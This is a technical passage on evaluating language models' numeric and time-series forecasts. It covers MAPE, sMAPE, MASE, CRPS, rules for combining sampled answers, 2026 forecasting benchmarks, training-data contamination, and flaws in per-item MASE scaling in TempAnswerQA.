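Optimizing for a metric can also make a model's answers look inconsistent. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) considers two independent quantities with the same skewed distribution, each with a mean of 2. The best answer under MAPE is 0.69 for each quantity but 2.67 for their total, nearly twice the sum of the separate answers. The medians, 1.68 for each and 3.67 for the total, don't add up either, but the means, 2 and 4, do. So a model could give the best answers under MAPE for the revenues of two divisions and the whole company, yet appear to have made an arithmetic mistake.

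### Combining a language model's sampled answers

A language model assigns a probability to every string of digits it could write, and these probabilities partly show how uncertain it is about a number. Models usually produce a single answer by greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest next piece of text at each step and so approximates the likeliest answer. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is the right choice for exact match (EM) but not for most other metrics. The paper proposes sampling several answers from the model and combining them with the rule that suits the metric.

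They illustrate this with a review that calls a keyboard suitable for fast typists. A model has to guess the reviewer's star rating and assigns a probability of 30% to 1 star, 30% to 3 stars and 40% to 5 stars. The table adds MAPE and sMAPE to their example.

| Metric | How to combine the answers | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| EM | Take the most common | 5 |
| Squared error | Take the mean | 3.2 |
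| MAE and MASE | Take the median | 3 |
| MAPE | Take the median after weighting each answer by $1/y$ | 1 |
| sMAPE | Try each answer and keep the one with the lowest average sMAPE against the rest | 3 |

The rule for sMAPE only has to check the possible values, because the best answer is always one of them.

The choice of rule matters less when the model is fairly confident. If it gives one positive number a probability above 50%, that number is the best answer under EM, MAE, MASE and sMAPE, but a different answer can still score better under MAPE. Suppose a model thinks there is a 60% chance that a bridge took 48 months to build and a 40% chance that it took 10. Answering 48 has an expected MAPE of 152%, while answering 10, which the model considers less likely, has an expected MAPE of 47.5%.

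The gains from combining answers have been modest. Lukasik and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from Google's PaLM 2 models and gave more likely answers more weight. On star ratings for Amazon reviews, taking the median lowered the smallest model's MAE from 0.495 with greedy decoding to 0.474. For the largest model tested, MAE fell only from 0.294 to 0.291. Larger models sometimes spread their probability less widely, so combining their answers has less room to reduce the error.

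*RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) tested the approach on four newer models and six datasets of quality and similarity ratings. Compared with asking the model for a rating directly, combining sampled answers raised the average correlation with the true ratings from 0.55 to 0.56, but it also raised RMSE from 25.1% to 25.5% of the rating range. The rule finds the best summary of the model's distribution of answers, which doesn't help much if that distribution is inaccurate.

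Training can improve the model's predicted distribution itself. Lukasik and colleagues' follow-up method, RAFT, fine-tunes models to bring the mean of that distribution close to the true value. RAFT lowered the RMSE to 15.7% in Su and Lease's comparison. Their own method, RELISH, which adds a small component that calculates a number directly from the model's internal states, reached 12.6%. *TRACT* (2025) combines RAFT's approach with written reasoning, and *REAL* (2026) extends it to reinforcement learning.

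Most of this work uses ratings on a fixed scale, where no answer can be very far off. With open-ended quantities, outliers are also a problem. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, warn that a model that writes numbers digit by digit has a tiny chance of producing an arbitrarily large one, and one such answer can badly distort the sample mean. If four sampled durations are 10 days and the fifth is 10,000, the mean is 2,008 days and the median is still 10.

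Some forecasting systems already use the median for this reason. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) takes the median of five sampled forecasts of how many days a merger will take to complete. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) combines answers from different models by majority vote for categories and by median for numbers. The median is also the right choice for MAE and MASE, and usually a good one for sMAPE.

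### Whether the prompt should name the metric

A typical benchmark question asks how long something took or how much it cost, without saying what counts as a good guess. Gneiting quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who noticed the same problem in surveys of professional forecasters. When asked only for their "best prediction", some forecasters may report a mean and others a median or the most likely value, and users often assume that every answer is a mean. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) calls it incoherent to score a forecaster's mean by absolute error, because a forecaster who knew the metric would have reported the median.

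Some prompts for language models name the metric. The prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) explains, with a worked example, that the model's stated confidence will be scored with a version of the Brier score (the squared difference between a probability and the outcome). *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses two prompts that ask for the probability of a medical outcome, one of which also states that the answer will be scored by squared error.

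For numeric answers, asking the model for a specific statistic is probably better than naming the metric. "Give your median estimate" is clear and suits MAE and MASE. If the prompt says "Your answer will be scored by sMAPE", the model must also work out what sMAPE rewards, so the score would partly measure its knowledge of forecasting metrics.

No prompt can make one answer ideal for every metric. Abbood and colleagues score the same answers by EM, sMAPE and MASE, but a model that is unsure between several values may have to choose between the most likely value, which suits EM, and the median, which suits MASE. Benchmark designers could prompt for both values. Otherwise, a small difference in MASE between two models may reflect how they choose an answer rather than differences in knowledge.

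### What a single number hides

Even the ideal single-number answer doesn't show how sure the model was. If one model is 95% sure that a person was 48 and another is guessing among all ages from 20 to 76, both may answer 48 and get the same score under any of these metrics. According to *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025), reducing a distribution to a single number discards all information about uncertainty.

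One remedy is to ask the model for a range as well as a single number. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models forecast how another language model's error will fall during training, giving a median and an 80% interval for each point. In one example, the medians had an MAE of 0.045, compared with 1.24 for repeating the last value, and all eight true values fell inside the intervals. Accurate 80% intervals would contain 6.4 of the eight on average, so these may have been slightly too wide, but eight values are too few to tell.

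A more complete remedy is to score the whole distribution with a proper scoring rule, one on which forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. For numbers, a common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}[x\ge y]\big)^2\,dx,$$

where $F(x)$ is the stated probability that the value is at most $x$, and $\mathbf{1}[x\ge y]$ is 1 if $x$ is at least the true value $y$ and 0 otherwise. If the forecaster puts all the probability on one number, CRPS equals the absolute error, so it has the same unit as the quantity. *OpenEstimate* (2025), a benchmark in which language models state distributions for uncertain quantities, removes the unit much as MASE does, by dividing a model's CRPS by that of a statistical baseline. For the fair die, the best single answer has an expected CRPS of 1.5,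 while stating that all six faces are equally likely lowers it to 0.97.

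## Scoring language models that forecast time series

MASE can be used unchanged when a language model's task is to continue a series of numbers, because the scale $Q$ can be computed from the past values in the prompt and a naive forecast is an obvious baseline. It is harder to get a usable list of numbers from a text model and to make sure that the answers weren't in its training data.

General-purpose language models such as GPT and Claude can forecast a time series by reading it as text. Time-series foundation models are neural networks trained on large collections of series, and they can only forecast. Some borrow their design from language models. Amazon's Chronos, for example, converts each value into one of a fixed set of tokens and predicts the next token, as a language model does with text. But Chronos was trained on series rather than text, so its scores aren't evidence of what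 GPT or Claude can do.

### From numbers to text and back

The prompt in *GIFT-Eval-CTX* gives the model a list of past values and the number of steps to forecast. The required output is a JSON object containing exactly that many numbers and nothing else. The prompt repeats the required length at the end because models often returned too many or too few values in early tests.

Despite the repetition, the models often returned the wrong number of values for long forecasts. The length was nearly always right for forecasts of 30 to 60 steps, but at 480 or 600 steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol returned the right number of values 38.9% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 only 2.3%. The researchers cut off excess values and padded short answers, so the MASE partly measures how well a model counts. If a model skips one hour of a daily cycle, every later value is off by an hour, even if the shape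 of the forecast is perfect.

In *Evaluating LLMs' Ability to Understand Numerical Time Series for Text Generation*, Arai, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025) marked any badly formatted answer wrong. Some models had replied with formulas or long explanations, so the researchers put five worked examples in the prompts and told the models to give only numbers. Marking unreadable answers wrong works for accuracy scores. Unlike sMAPE, MASE has no maximum error to assign to such answers, so an evaluator has to substitute another forecast or drop the series, and either choice can change the result.

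In *WhatIf-Bench*, Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) asked models only for the median, because requests for many points of the probability distribution exceeded the models' output limits and caused formatting errors. The median is also the forecast that minimizes expected MASE.

### Small amounts of noise

Early results suggested that language models could match specialised forecasters without any training on the series. In *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared language models with stronger competitors, including two simple linear models. The linear models were trained only on the single sequence in the language model's prompt, so neither side had more data. The table shows the MAE on a collection of real series, before and after they added two kinds of noise.

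| Method | Original data | Gaussian noise | Missing-value noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.733 | 0.912 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.701 | 0.887 | 0.846 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.721 | 1.031 | 1.000 |
| DLinear-S (linear) | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.711 |
| RLinear-S (linear) | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.744 |

On the original data, GPT-4 had the lowest MAE but a higher mean squared error than the linear models, which suggests it made some large errors. Missing-value noise raised its MAE by 31% and DLinear-S's by less than 1%. GPT-4 continued clean mathematical curves perfectly, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, made its errors much larger.

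Smoothing the data first lowered GPT-4o's MAE from 0.232 to 0.200 on one dataset but raised it from 0.360 to 0.372 on exchange rates. On all three datasets in this test, the better of the two linear models had a lower error than any language model. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is how language models split numbers into tokens, which can make a tiny change in value look like a large change in the text, but they did not test this.

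The models are now several generations old, and some of the comparisons used only the last test window of each dataset to save money. The design is now more useful than the scores. A linear model fitted to the prompt's own data is a much stronger baseline than repeating the last value, and it takes almost no compute to run.

### sMAPE and MASE on economic growth

Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, report both metrics for the same forecasts. They tested time-series foundation models, not general-purpose language models, on New Zealand's annual growth rates, measured every quarter from 1999 to 2024. At each quarter a model saw the earlier values and forecast the next one. These are some of the results for national GDP, with sMAPE converted from the study's 0 to 200% scale:

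| Method | MAE, percentage points | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 1.44 | 24.5% | 1.01 |
| ARIMA | 1.49 | 25% | 1.05 |
| TimeGPT | 1.49 | 26% | 1.05 |
| Chronos, small | 1.22 | 24.5% | 0.86 |
| Moirai, base | 0.48 | 10% | 0.34 |

Chronos's average error is 15% smaller than that of repeating the last value, but its sMAPE is no better. sMAPE is poorly suited to growth rates because they can be close to zero or change sign, and a few such quarters can hide a real improvement in the others. MASE does show the improvement, although it was not statistically significant for Chronos in a Diebold–Mariano test. The base version of Salesforce's Moirai had a statistically significant advantage over repeating the last value.

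Dividing MAE by MASE gives a scale of about 1.4 percentage points for the whole period but 6.8 points for 2020 to 2022, so Jetwiriyanon and colleagues seem to have recalculated $Q$ from each period's own values. Repeating the last value therefore still scores close to 1 in the pandemic (0.94), even though its average error rose to 6.42 points. Calculated this way, a MASE below 1 means roughly that a model beat the naive forecast over the same quarters, but the score no longer shows that forecasts became far less accurate.

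Moirai's MASE for the pandemic years was 0.30, an error 68% below the naive forecast's, which is suspiciously good. Part of the rebound was predictable, because annual growth compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, but no one could have predicted a lockdown from past growth rates. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues attribute Moirai's accuracy to its design and its training on a huge variety of series, but they also acknowledge that the training data may have included the test series.

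### Language models against specialised forecasters in 2026

*GIFT-Eval-CTX*, published in October 2026, tested newer language models on 10,000 forecasting problems from 20 datasets on subjects such as traffic, electricity and web services. The scores below are relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which scores 1.

| Model, given only past values | 30–60 steps | 480–600 steps | 720–900 steps | Overall |
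|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 (time series) | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.780 |
| Chronos-2 (time series) | 0.764 | 0.803 | 0.848 | 0.795 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (language) | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 | 0.953 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (language) | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 | 1.109 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's errors were 4.7% smaller than the seasonal naive forecast's, compared with 22% smaller for Google's TimesFM-3. The selection of problems should, if anything, have helped the language models, because the researchers kept a problem only if every time-series model they tried had an average error of at least 10% of the range of the future values. But the language models had to write out every number without running code, and the miscounted answers probably account for part of their poor results on long forecasts.

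The researchers then gave the language models a description of the future values, including the highest and lowest values and the timing of sudden changes. GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved from 0.953 to 0.565. This shows that the model can turn a description into numbers, but 0.565 isn't a forecasting score in the usual sense because the description came from the true outcome.

Language models did better than time-series models on *WhatIf-Bench*, also from October 2026, where past values alone are not enough to make the forecast. Its series come from simulations of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. A model is given the target's response to earlier changes in up to five other quantities and must forecast its response to one more change. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error 72.5% below that of repeating the last value, compared with 58.4% below for the best time-series model,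 t0-gamma. The metric was total absolute error as a share of the total actual values, not MASE.

Claude's advantage came from working out a rule from examples, but the rule did not always extend to new conditions. Its improvement over the naive forecast was 84.8% when the final change repeated an earlier one, but 50.3% when that change went beyond the range in the history. With five quantities changing together, its improvement under new conditions fell to 19%, below t0-gamma's 27%. These four figures use the benchmark's main metric, on which Claude's overall score is also 72.5%. Claude also took about 270 seconds per series, while t0-gamma took 0.04.

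The result depends heavily on the information in the prompt. When the prompt contains only a list of numbers, a small specialised model is more accurate than a language model and thousands of times cheaper. Both language models date from spring and summer 2026, and later ones may have narrowed the gap.

### One ranking from many MASE values

A plain average is a poor way to combine a benchmark's scores across dozens of datasets, because one very large score can distort it. For example, the time-series model FlowState has a MASE of 0.31 on some web-service data and 34.6 on daily Covid deaths, according to results files visible in *ADD tempo ensemble*, a change that the user idevede proposed to the leaderboard of GIFT-Eval, the parent benchmark of *GIFT-Eval-CTX*. In a plain average of FlowState's 97 scores, the Covid score alone would contribute 0.36, which is more than the model's entire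 MASE on the web-service data.

GIFT-Eval's rule avoids this in three steps. For each combination of dataset, frequency and forecast length, the evaluator averages a model's MASE over all the series. The evaluator divides this average by the seasonal naive forecast's average for the same group, and then takes the geometric mean of the results. If $M_g$ is the model's average MASE in group $g$, $N_g$ is the seasonal naive forecast's and there are $G$ groups, the final score is

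$$\left(\prod_{g=1}^{G}\frac{M_g}{N_g}\right)^{1/G} = \frac{\left(\prod_g M_g\right)^{1/G}}{\left(\prod_g N_g\right)^{1/G}}.$$

A score of 1 here means a tie with the seasonal naive forecast on the test data, unlike a score of 1 on an ordinary MASE. The right-hand side also shows that the baseline divides every model's score by the same number. A different baseline would therefore change what a score of 1 represents but not the ranking of the models, whereas with an arithmetic mean of ratios it could change the ranking too.

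fev-bench, a benchmark that includes 46 tasks with additional variables such as prices or weather, uses two other summaries, which Ashok and colleagues adopted. The skill score is the percentage by which a model reduces the naive forecast's error, so a relative error of 0.78 is a skill of 22%. The win rate is the share of tasks on which a model beats another model, averaged over all its opponents.

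Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues (2026), in *TempusBench*, rank 53 forecasting methods by win rate. If no scores are tied, this is just the average rank in another form. A model that comes $r$th out of $K$ on a task has beaten $K-r$ of its $K-1$ opponents, so its win rate on that task is

$$\frac{K-r}{K-1}.$$

TiRex leads on single series, with a win rate of 75.1% by MASE. If every method ran on every task, even this leading method ranked only about 14th out of 53 on average.

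Win rates are insensitive to outliers because they ignore the margin of each win. A model that wins nine tasks by 1% and loses the tenth by a factor of 50 has a win rate of 90% against that opponent. Win rates also depend on which other models are compared. Eleven of the 53 methods in *TempusBench* are versions of Chronos, so doing well against Chronos raises a model's overall win rate a lot.

Win rates also make MASE nearly redundant, because the forecast with the lower MAE on a single series always has the lower MASE too. TiRex's win rate is 75.1% by both metrics, and the seasonal naive forecast's is 29.4% by MAE and 29.7% by MASE.

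The next table gives the best results in four 2026 comparisons. One of them is TimesX, a benchmark from *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). TimesX follows GIFT-Eval's approach but gives language models news and other text as well as the numbers.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best time-series model | Best language model | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
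| *TempusBench*, April | MASE win rate (higher is better) | TiRex, 75.1% | None tested | 29.7% |
| TimesX, July | Relative MASE (lower is better) | TimesFM-2.5, 0.645 | GPT-4o with text, 0.643 | 1 |
| *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, October | Relative MASE (lower is better) | TimesFM-3, 0.780 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.953 | 1 |
| *WhatIf-Bench*, October | Skill (higher is better) | t0-gamma, 58.4% | Claude Opus 4.8, 72.5% | 0% |

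On GIFT-Eval itself, the time-series model *Reverso* (2026) had an overall MASE of 0.706 in February. Scores from different rows can't be compared. GPT-4o's 0.643 on TimesX doesn't show that it forecasts better than GPT-5.6 Sol, because TimesX problems require forecasts of only 12 steps, include text and aren't selected for difficulty. The best score on TimesX, 0.619, came from a simple average of the forecasts of TimesFM-2.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google language model.

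### Beating the naive forecast without skill

When most values in a series are zero, a model can get a MASE well below 1 by always forecasting zero. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) tested Chronos on daily rainfall records from the United States. About 73% of the days were dry, and Chronos's median forecast was almost always zero. Its average MASE was 0.6398, the same as for a forecast of no rain on any day. Larger versions of Chronos had exactly the same MASE as the smallest on at least 97% of the test windows. Yang and colleagues recommend checking that a metric changes from one model to another before relying on it.

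Many benchmark series come from the same public archives as the models' training data, so a model may have already seen the values it is supposed to predict. This contamination, or leakage, can lower the model's error but not the naive forecast's, so dividing by the naive forecast's error doesn't correct for it. GIFT-Eval's leaderboard lists models with known leakage below the others, but researchers disagree about which models those are. Goktas and colleagues write that every foundation model on GIFT-Eval except Moirai 2 had test data in its training set, whereas Liu and colleagues describe TimesFM-2.5 as free of leakage.

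How much contamination helps a model seems to depend on how often the data appeared in training. Yang and colleagues compared rain gauges in Chronos's training files with nearby gauges outside them, over the same years. Chronos forecast the gauges in its training files no better than the others. After adjusting for difficulty, any advantage was at most 5.2% of the model's training loss, or 5.7% when they treated neighbouring gauges as related. They could not use MASE because it didn't respond to the model. They estimate that Chronos was trained on each day of these records only about once. When they planted exact copies in the training data of six models, five began to forecast the copied data noticeably better after between 8 and 80 exposures.

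Liu and colleagues compared language models' errors in forecasting Google search trends before and after June 2024, when the training data of two of the models ended.

| Model | Relative MASE before | Relative MASE after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (language) | 0.514 | 0.594 | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (language) | 0.606 | 0.681 | 12.4% |
| TimesFM-2.5 (time series) | 0.563 | 0.573 | 1.8% |
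| Moirai 2 (time series) | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.7% |

The time-series models serve as a control. Their errors hardly changed, so the later data can't have been much harder to forecast from the numbers alone. Gemini, however, beats TimesFM-2.5 on the earlier data and loses to it on the later data. Its better result on the earlier data could have come from memorising the search figures or from knowing what happened in the news that year.

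Evaluators usually test only on recent data to avoid values the model saw in training, but this doesn't make the comparison entirely fair. In Yang and colleagues' records, rainfall after mid-2024 was easier to forecast than rainfall from 2010 to 2014 for reasons unrelated to training. That difference was about twice as large as the one they wanted to measure. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) adds that new values from a familiar source still favour a model that trained on older values from that source.

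Contamination makes some of the 2026 results more doubtful than others. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* uses public data, which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 may have seen in training. That could only have improved their scores, so it can't explain why they lost to the time-series models. Contamination is also unlikely to explain Claude's win on *WhatIf-Bench*, because the researchers generated those series themselves.

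## Scaling errors when the questions have no time order

In a time series, repeating the previous value gives a baseline forecast, but most benchmark questions don't form a series. If one question asks when a racing driver won a title and the next asks when a bridge opened, the first answer doesn't help predict the second. An evaluator could still average the absolute differences between consecutive true answers, but the result would depend on the order of the questions. For the years 1980, 1995, 1999 and 2026, the average difference is 15.3 years. If the same years are listed as 1995, 1980, 2026 and 1999, the average is 29.3 years, which would roughly halve every scaled error.

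### The mean as the baseline

Statisticians call data of this kind cross-sectional. For such data, the 2014 edition of Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook uses a baseline that answers every question with the mean of the true answers. If there are $N$ questions and their true answers have the mean $\bar{y}$, the scale is the average distance from that mean, known as the mean absolute deviation:

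$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|y_i-\bar{y}|, \qquad \mathrm{MASE} = \frac{\mathrm{MAE}}{D}.$$

This is pooled scaling, because we divide every error in the group by the same number. The four years above have a mean of 2000 and lie 20, 5, 1 and 26 years from it, so $D$ is 13 years. A model that misses each of them by 9 years has a MASE of 9/13, or 0.69.

A model that always answers with the mean $\bar{y}$ scores exactly 1, because its error on each question is $|\bar{y}-y_i|$ and so its MAE equals the scale $D$. Any model that scores below 1 beats this baseline, since the errors and the scale come from the same questions. On a time series, the scale comes from earlier data, so a score of 1 doesn't necessarily mean a tie with the naive forecast.

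However, this baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses the mean of the correct answers, which nobody taking the test knows. By contrast, a shop that forecasts sales by repeating last month's figure uses only what it already knows.

The constant answer with the lowest absolute error is the median, not the mean, so always answering 1997 in the example scores 0.96. The median's advantage is larger when a few answers are much bigger than the rest. For durations of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 days, $D$ is 28 days and always answering 3 scores 0.65. A model can therefore score well under 1 by giving the same typical answer every time. The median's score can't fall below 0.5, because the distance between the mean and the median is never more than the average distance of the answers from the median.

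The textbook version also works for dates, because the calendar's starting point cancels out, as it does in a time series. If the four years are counted from 1900, their mean is 100 and $D$ is still 13. Full dates work the same way once the evaluator converts them to a count of days or seconds.

### Dividing each error by its own distance from the mean

Abbood and colleagues adapted MASE in this way for TempAnswerQA, their benchmark of 3,434 questions with dates or durations as answers. They describe the errors as scaled by the mean absolute deviation of the dataset, which is pooled scaling. But the formula printed in Abbood and colleagues' paper is different. It first gives each question a score of its own,

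$$q_i = \frac{|y_i-\hat{y}_i|}{|y_i-m_u|},$$

and then averages these scores. Here $m_u$ stands for the mean true answer to all questions that share the time unit $u$. The divisor contains no average of the distances, so each error has its own. This is per-item scaling, and it gives very different results on the four years:

| True year | Distance from the mean | Model's error | Pooled scaling | Per-item scaling |
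|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 20 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 1995 | 5 | 9 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 1999 | 1 | 9 | 0.69 | 9 |
| 2026 | 26 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Average | 13 | 9 | 0.69 | 2.9 |

The model misses by 9 years on every question, but the question whose answer is 1999 contributes more than three-quarters of the per-item total, only because 1999 is close to the average of the other answers.

The per-item score is also unstable. Suppose the evaluator replaces the question about 2026 with one about a slightly earlier year, and the model still misses all four answers by 9 years.

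| Fourth true year | Mean of the four | Pooled scaling | Per-item scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2000 | 0.69 | 2.9 |
| 2025 | 1999.75 | 0.71 | 3.7 |
| 2024 | 1999.5 | 0.73 | 5.2 |
| 2023 | 1999.25 | 0.76 | 9.7 |
| 2022 | 1999 | 0.78 | Undefined |

In the last row the mean is exactly 1999, so the error on the 1999 question has a divisor of zero.

Per-item scaling can reverse a ranking within a single group, which pooled scaling cannot do. Suppose that on the original four years, Model G misses by 20, 20, 1 and 20 years and Model H by 2, 2, 10 and 2. H has a lower MAE than G (4 years against 15.25) and a lower pooled MASE (0.31 against 1.17). But with per-item scaling, H scores 2.6 and G scores 1.7, so G ranks higher.

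Per-item scaling divides each error by the error the mean answer would make on the same question. This is Armstrong and Collopy's relative absolute error with the mean answer as the benchmark instead of a random walk, so it brings back the unstable ratios that Hyndman and Koehler designed MASE to avoid. Franses's statistical argument for MASE doesn't apply to per-item scaling either, because it depends on all the errors having the same divisor.

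In a time series, dividing by the random walk's error at least adjusts for how hard the value was to predict. That reasoning doesn't apply to unrelated questions. A title won in 1999 is no easier to date than one won in 1980 just because the other answers in the benchmark average 2000.

Besides capping the ratios at 10, Armstrong and Collopy raised any ratio below 0.01 to 0.01 and took the geometric mean. This would reduce the per-item score in the example from 2.9 to 1.26. But it works badly for language models. They often get an answer exactly right, and the choice of floor would then affect the score more than the model's errors. If a model answers 80% of the questions perfectly and has a scaled error of 1 on the others, the geometric mean is 0.025 with a floor of 0.01 and 0.004 with a floor of 0.001.

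### The racing driver's scaled error

One of Abbood and colleagues' examples suggests which version they used. The question asks in which year the racing driver Jenson Button won his first championship. The correct answer is 2009, but Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered 2018. The paper gives this nine-year error a scaled error of 5.12, so the divisor must have been

$$\frac{9}{5.12} \approx 1.76 \text{ years}.$$

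Under pooled scaling, the true answers in the group would have to lie an average of only 1.76 years from their mean. TempAnswerQA has 305 calendar-year answers from questions about Wikipedia tables. Even if all 305 formed one group, their distances from the mean could add up to only about 537 years, and six answers a century from the mean would exceed that total. The paper's charts show these answers spread over centuries.

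Under per-item scaling, the mean only has to be 1.76 years from 2009, at about 2007 or 2011. That is rather late for answers that go back so far, but much more plausible than an average spread of under two years. The published score therefore probably comes from the formula as printed. This is an inference from a single score, and only the code used to compute it could confirm it.

If the inference is right, the 5.12 is a poor measure of how bad the mistake was. Abbood and colleagues justify the high score by saying that athletic careers are short, but the divisor contains no information about careers. The same nine-year error for a driver who first won in 1980 would score about 0.3, because 1980 is far from the group's mean.

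The paper's baseline scores don't quite fit either version. Always answering the mean should score 1 under per-item scaling too, because each error equals its own divisor. Abbood and colleagues report scores of 7.35, 123.88, 4.60 and 0.26 for this baseline on the four parts of the benchmark, so they can't have used exactly the same means for the baseline's answers and the divisors.

Rounding might explain the high scores. If a mean of 16.98 is rounded down to 16 for the baseline's answer and the true answer is 17, the baseline's per-item error is 1/0.02, or 50, while a pooled score would hardly change. But rounding wouldn't explain a score of 0.26. Whatever the cause, a score of 1 in the paper's results doesn't reliably indicate a tie with the mean baseline.

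### How the choice of group changes the score

Pooled scaling avoids these problems, but someone still has to decide which questions share a divisor. The table uses invented answers to show how much the score for a 10-year error in a person's age varies across three possible groups.

| Group | True answers | Mean | $D$ | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages at a first senior match | 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 | 18 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
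| Ages at death | 50, 65, 75, 85, 100 | 75 | 14 | 0.71 |
| Both together | All ten | 46.5 | 28.5 | 0.35 |

A 10-year error is large for age at a sporting debut and modest for age at death. It looks smaller in the combined group than in either separate group, because $D$ then includes the age gap between young players and old people.

Abbood and colleagues grouped the answers by time unit and by dataset split, the four parts their source datasets were already divided into. This separates days from years but doesn't separate different kinds of question. The 1,194 Wikipedia questions with answers in years include how long Art Carney worked as an actor (54 years) and how old the handball player Emilie Arntzen was when she joined her first senior club (16). Questions as different as these share a mean when they are in the same split.

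The problem was more obvious in the other half of the benchmark, which comes from the Test of Time dataset. Answers labelled "years" included both durations below 100 and calendar years around 2000. Suppose a group contains durations of 10, 20, 30 and 40 years and the four calendar years from the earlier example. The mean is 1012.5, which is far from every answer, and $D$ is 987.5. A 9-year error then scores 0.009 in the pooled group, compared with 0.9 among the durations alone and 0.69 among the calendar years alone.

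Abbood and colleagues used HDBSCAN to separate such answers. This algorithm finds ranges where values are densely packed and treats each as a cluster. They required every cluster to contain at least 30% of the data and allowed the algorithm to return a single cluster. HDBSCAN split the year answers in Test of Time but left the Wikipedia groups unchanged.

Clustering works well when two kinds of answer are as far apart as these. But it uses only the numbers, so it puts an age of 54 and a 54-year career in the same cluster. The 30% minimum also prevents less common kinds of question from getting their own cluster. If a fifth of the answers in a group were time-zone differences, they would have to share a divisor with another kind of answer.

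Splitting a group can also raise scores when there is no real difference between its parts. If true answers are evenly spread from 0 to 100, $D$ is 25 and an error of 10 scores 0.4. Splitting the group at 50 makes $D$ 12.5 in each half, so the same error scores 0.8.

Another problem with small groups is that a single true answer can set the scale. The paper's chart of answers in days for one Wikipedia split extends to about 75,000 days, or more than 200 years. Suppose 49 answers average 100 days, with an average deviation of 50 days, and a fiftieth answer is 75,000 days. Adding the fiftieth raises $D$ from 50 days to about 2,940, and the score for a one-year error falls from 7.3 to 0.12. A group with only one question has a $D$ of zero.

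Evaluators who use pooled scaling should therefore publish each group's $D$ in its original unit. Readers can then see, for example, that a score of 0.69 means an average error of 9 years in a group where the answers typically differ from the mean by 13 years, and they can apply another scale if $D$ seems unsuitable.

### Whether spread measures plausibility

Abbood and colleagues want MASE to reflect a model's domain knowledge as well as remove units. They argue that people who know enough about a subject can often estimate a reasonable range for an answer, and that the spread of the true answers captures this range without human annotation. They therefore take a large scaled error to suggest that a model lacks "temporal domain knowledge", a sense of which times and durations are realistic.

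Ages are the most intuitive example, since few people live past 100. When asked for Arntzen's age at the first senior club, Qwen2.5-7B answered 6 instead of 16. The paper correctly notes that a professional handball player can't be six years old. But MASE measures only the distance from the correct answer, so an answer of 26, also wrong by 10 years, would get the same score under either kind of scaling, even though plenty of people play for a club at 26.

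sMAPE does score 6 worse than 26, at 45% against 24%, but only because it penalises low answers more heavily. For someone who died at 80, it would give 45% to a perfectly ordinary answer of 30 and 24% to an impossible answer of 130.

Two time zones differ by at most 26 hours, so Abbood and colleagues say that a model that knows this should never be wrong by more than that. They suggest that MASE can extract such limits from the data, but whether it does depends on which questions are grouped together. Suppose five time-zone questions have answers of 1, 3, 5, 8 and 13 hours. Their $D$ is 3.6, so an error of 30 hours, which exceeds the limit, gets a suitably poor score of 8.3. If the group also contains journeys of 24, 48, 72, 96 and 120 hours, $D$ rises to 36 and the same error scores 0.83, which is better than the mean baseline.

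Even in a group made up entirely of time-zone questions, a possible answer can score above 1. If the true differences are evenly spread from 0 to 26 hours, $D$ is 6.5, so a possible answer can have a scaled error as high as 4. A model that guessed at random within that range would score about 1.33 on average. Keeping every guess within the range takes some knowledge of time zones, yet the model would have a larger average error than one that always answered 13 hours. This weakens the paper's interpretation of a MASE above 1 as a larger error than a model with enough domain knowledge would make.

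Abbood and colleagues accept that some questions, such as when to sell a stock, have no plausible range, and they consider sMAPE easier to interpret for that example. Pooled MASE would still give a score, but its scale, $D$, would depend on which dates the question writer chose. If the correct sale dates are evenly spread over one year, $D$ is about 91 days and an error of 100 days scores 1.1. If they are spread over ten years, the same error scores 0.11. sMAPE would work if the question asked how many days to wait before selling, but the natural answer is a date, and they treat percentage errors as undefined for dates.

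The idea of domain knowledge is hardest to reconcile with artificial questions. Part of Test of Time consists of questions about randomly generated networks of facts, which are supplied in the prompt. Abbood and colleagues found that many of the answers to these questions were close together, in the 1980s. The program that wrote the questions produced this narrow spread, so even extensive knowledge of history need not help a model predict it.

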